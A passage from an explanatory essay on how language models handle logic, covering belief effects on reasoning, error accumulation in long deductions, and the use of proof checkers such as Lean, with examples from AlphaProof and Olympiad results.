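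An earlier version of the paper on symbolic mechanisms proposed a related explanation, that information about particular tokens leaks into the variables. The overlap has better support as a cause of belief effects, because Bertolazzi and colleagues changed it and measured the result. Under either explanation, the model represents logical form but doesn't keep it separate from content. Logical reasoning survived when researchers removed memorised text from a model, but this isn't evidence that the reasoning is independent of content, because weights can be separable from those that store memorised text and still mix logical form with plausibility.

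Belief effects show that neither people nor models apply rules the way a logic gate does. But because people make the same mistake as models, these effects can't show that a system can't follow rules, unless people can't either.

### Long deductions

Small errors add up in a long deduction. If each step is right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a chain of 10 steps is entirely right 90% of the time, and a chain of 100 only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the chain of 100 is entirely right 90% of the time.

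Real models can do worse than this formula predicts. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. The task required no knowledge or planning, only repeated lookup and addition. Yet accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors in the text. Reasoning models mostly avoided this, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps. Failures at a particular length are therefore a poor guide to what later models can do, but a processor's reliability does not decline with length in this way.

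Deduction also requires choosing which step to take. In 2022 Abulhair Saparov and He He tested models on deductions about invented creatures, so that the models couldn't rely on facts learned in training. Most individual steps were valid, but the models often went wrong when several valid steps were available and they picked one that led away from the conclusion.

### Exact logic from outside

A system can avoid many of these errors by having another program carry out the exact steps. If a model writes the sum 20 + 80 + 160 as code and an interpreter runs it, the answer is 260 whether the numbers count sheep or euros. A proof checker does the same for logic. In Lean, a widely used one, the rule about glorps looks like this:

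```
theorem all_rule (T : Type) (A B : T → Prop) (x : T)
    (h1 : ∀ y, A y → B y) (h2 : A x) : B x := h1 x h2
```

The premise `h1` states that every y that is A is also B, and `h2` states that x is A. The proof at the end, `h1 x h2`, applies `h1` to x and `h2`. Lean checks that each step has the required form and accepts the proof without using the meanings of A and B. If the second premise were that x is B and the goal were to prove that x is A, Lean would reject the same proof, however plausible the conclusion.

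Checking each step also keeps errors from accumulating, because the model can retry a rejected step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail to complete 100 steps nearly two times in three, but with checks and retries it finishes them in about 101 attempts on average. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, used Lean's checks both to train its network and to search for proofs. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean.

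A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 - 5 is 0. A theorem about differences can therefore have a valid proof but state something different from the original problem. Translating a problem correctly depends on understanding what it is about, so the network or the user has to do it.

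Logical rules don't determine which valid step to try. "Abe is a sparrow" implies "Abe is a sparrow or the moon is made of cheese", along with endless other conclusions. Shea describes this as the main drawback of computation that ignores content, since a rule that applies to everything doesn't indicate where to apply it. Learned associations are unreliable as proofs but good for suggesting which valid steps might be useful. The 2026 arrangement, in which a network proposes steps and a program checks them, uses each kind of computation for what it does well.

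A proof checker also makes the network's own logic harder to judge. A system with a checker never returns an invalid proof because the checker rejects them, and the network might still be biased towards believable conclusions. Results without a checker are more informative about the network. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language and no formal checker, so networks can carry out long and mostly valid arguments themselves. However, those problems don't test whether a network follows logic to a conclusion that seems implausible, because a true conclusion in mathematics is usually also the one that a well-trained model would rate as plausible.
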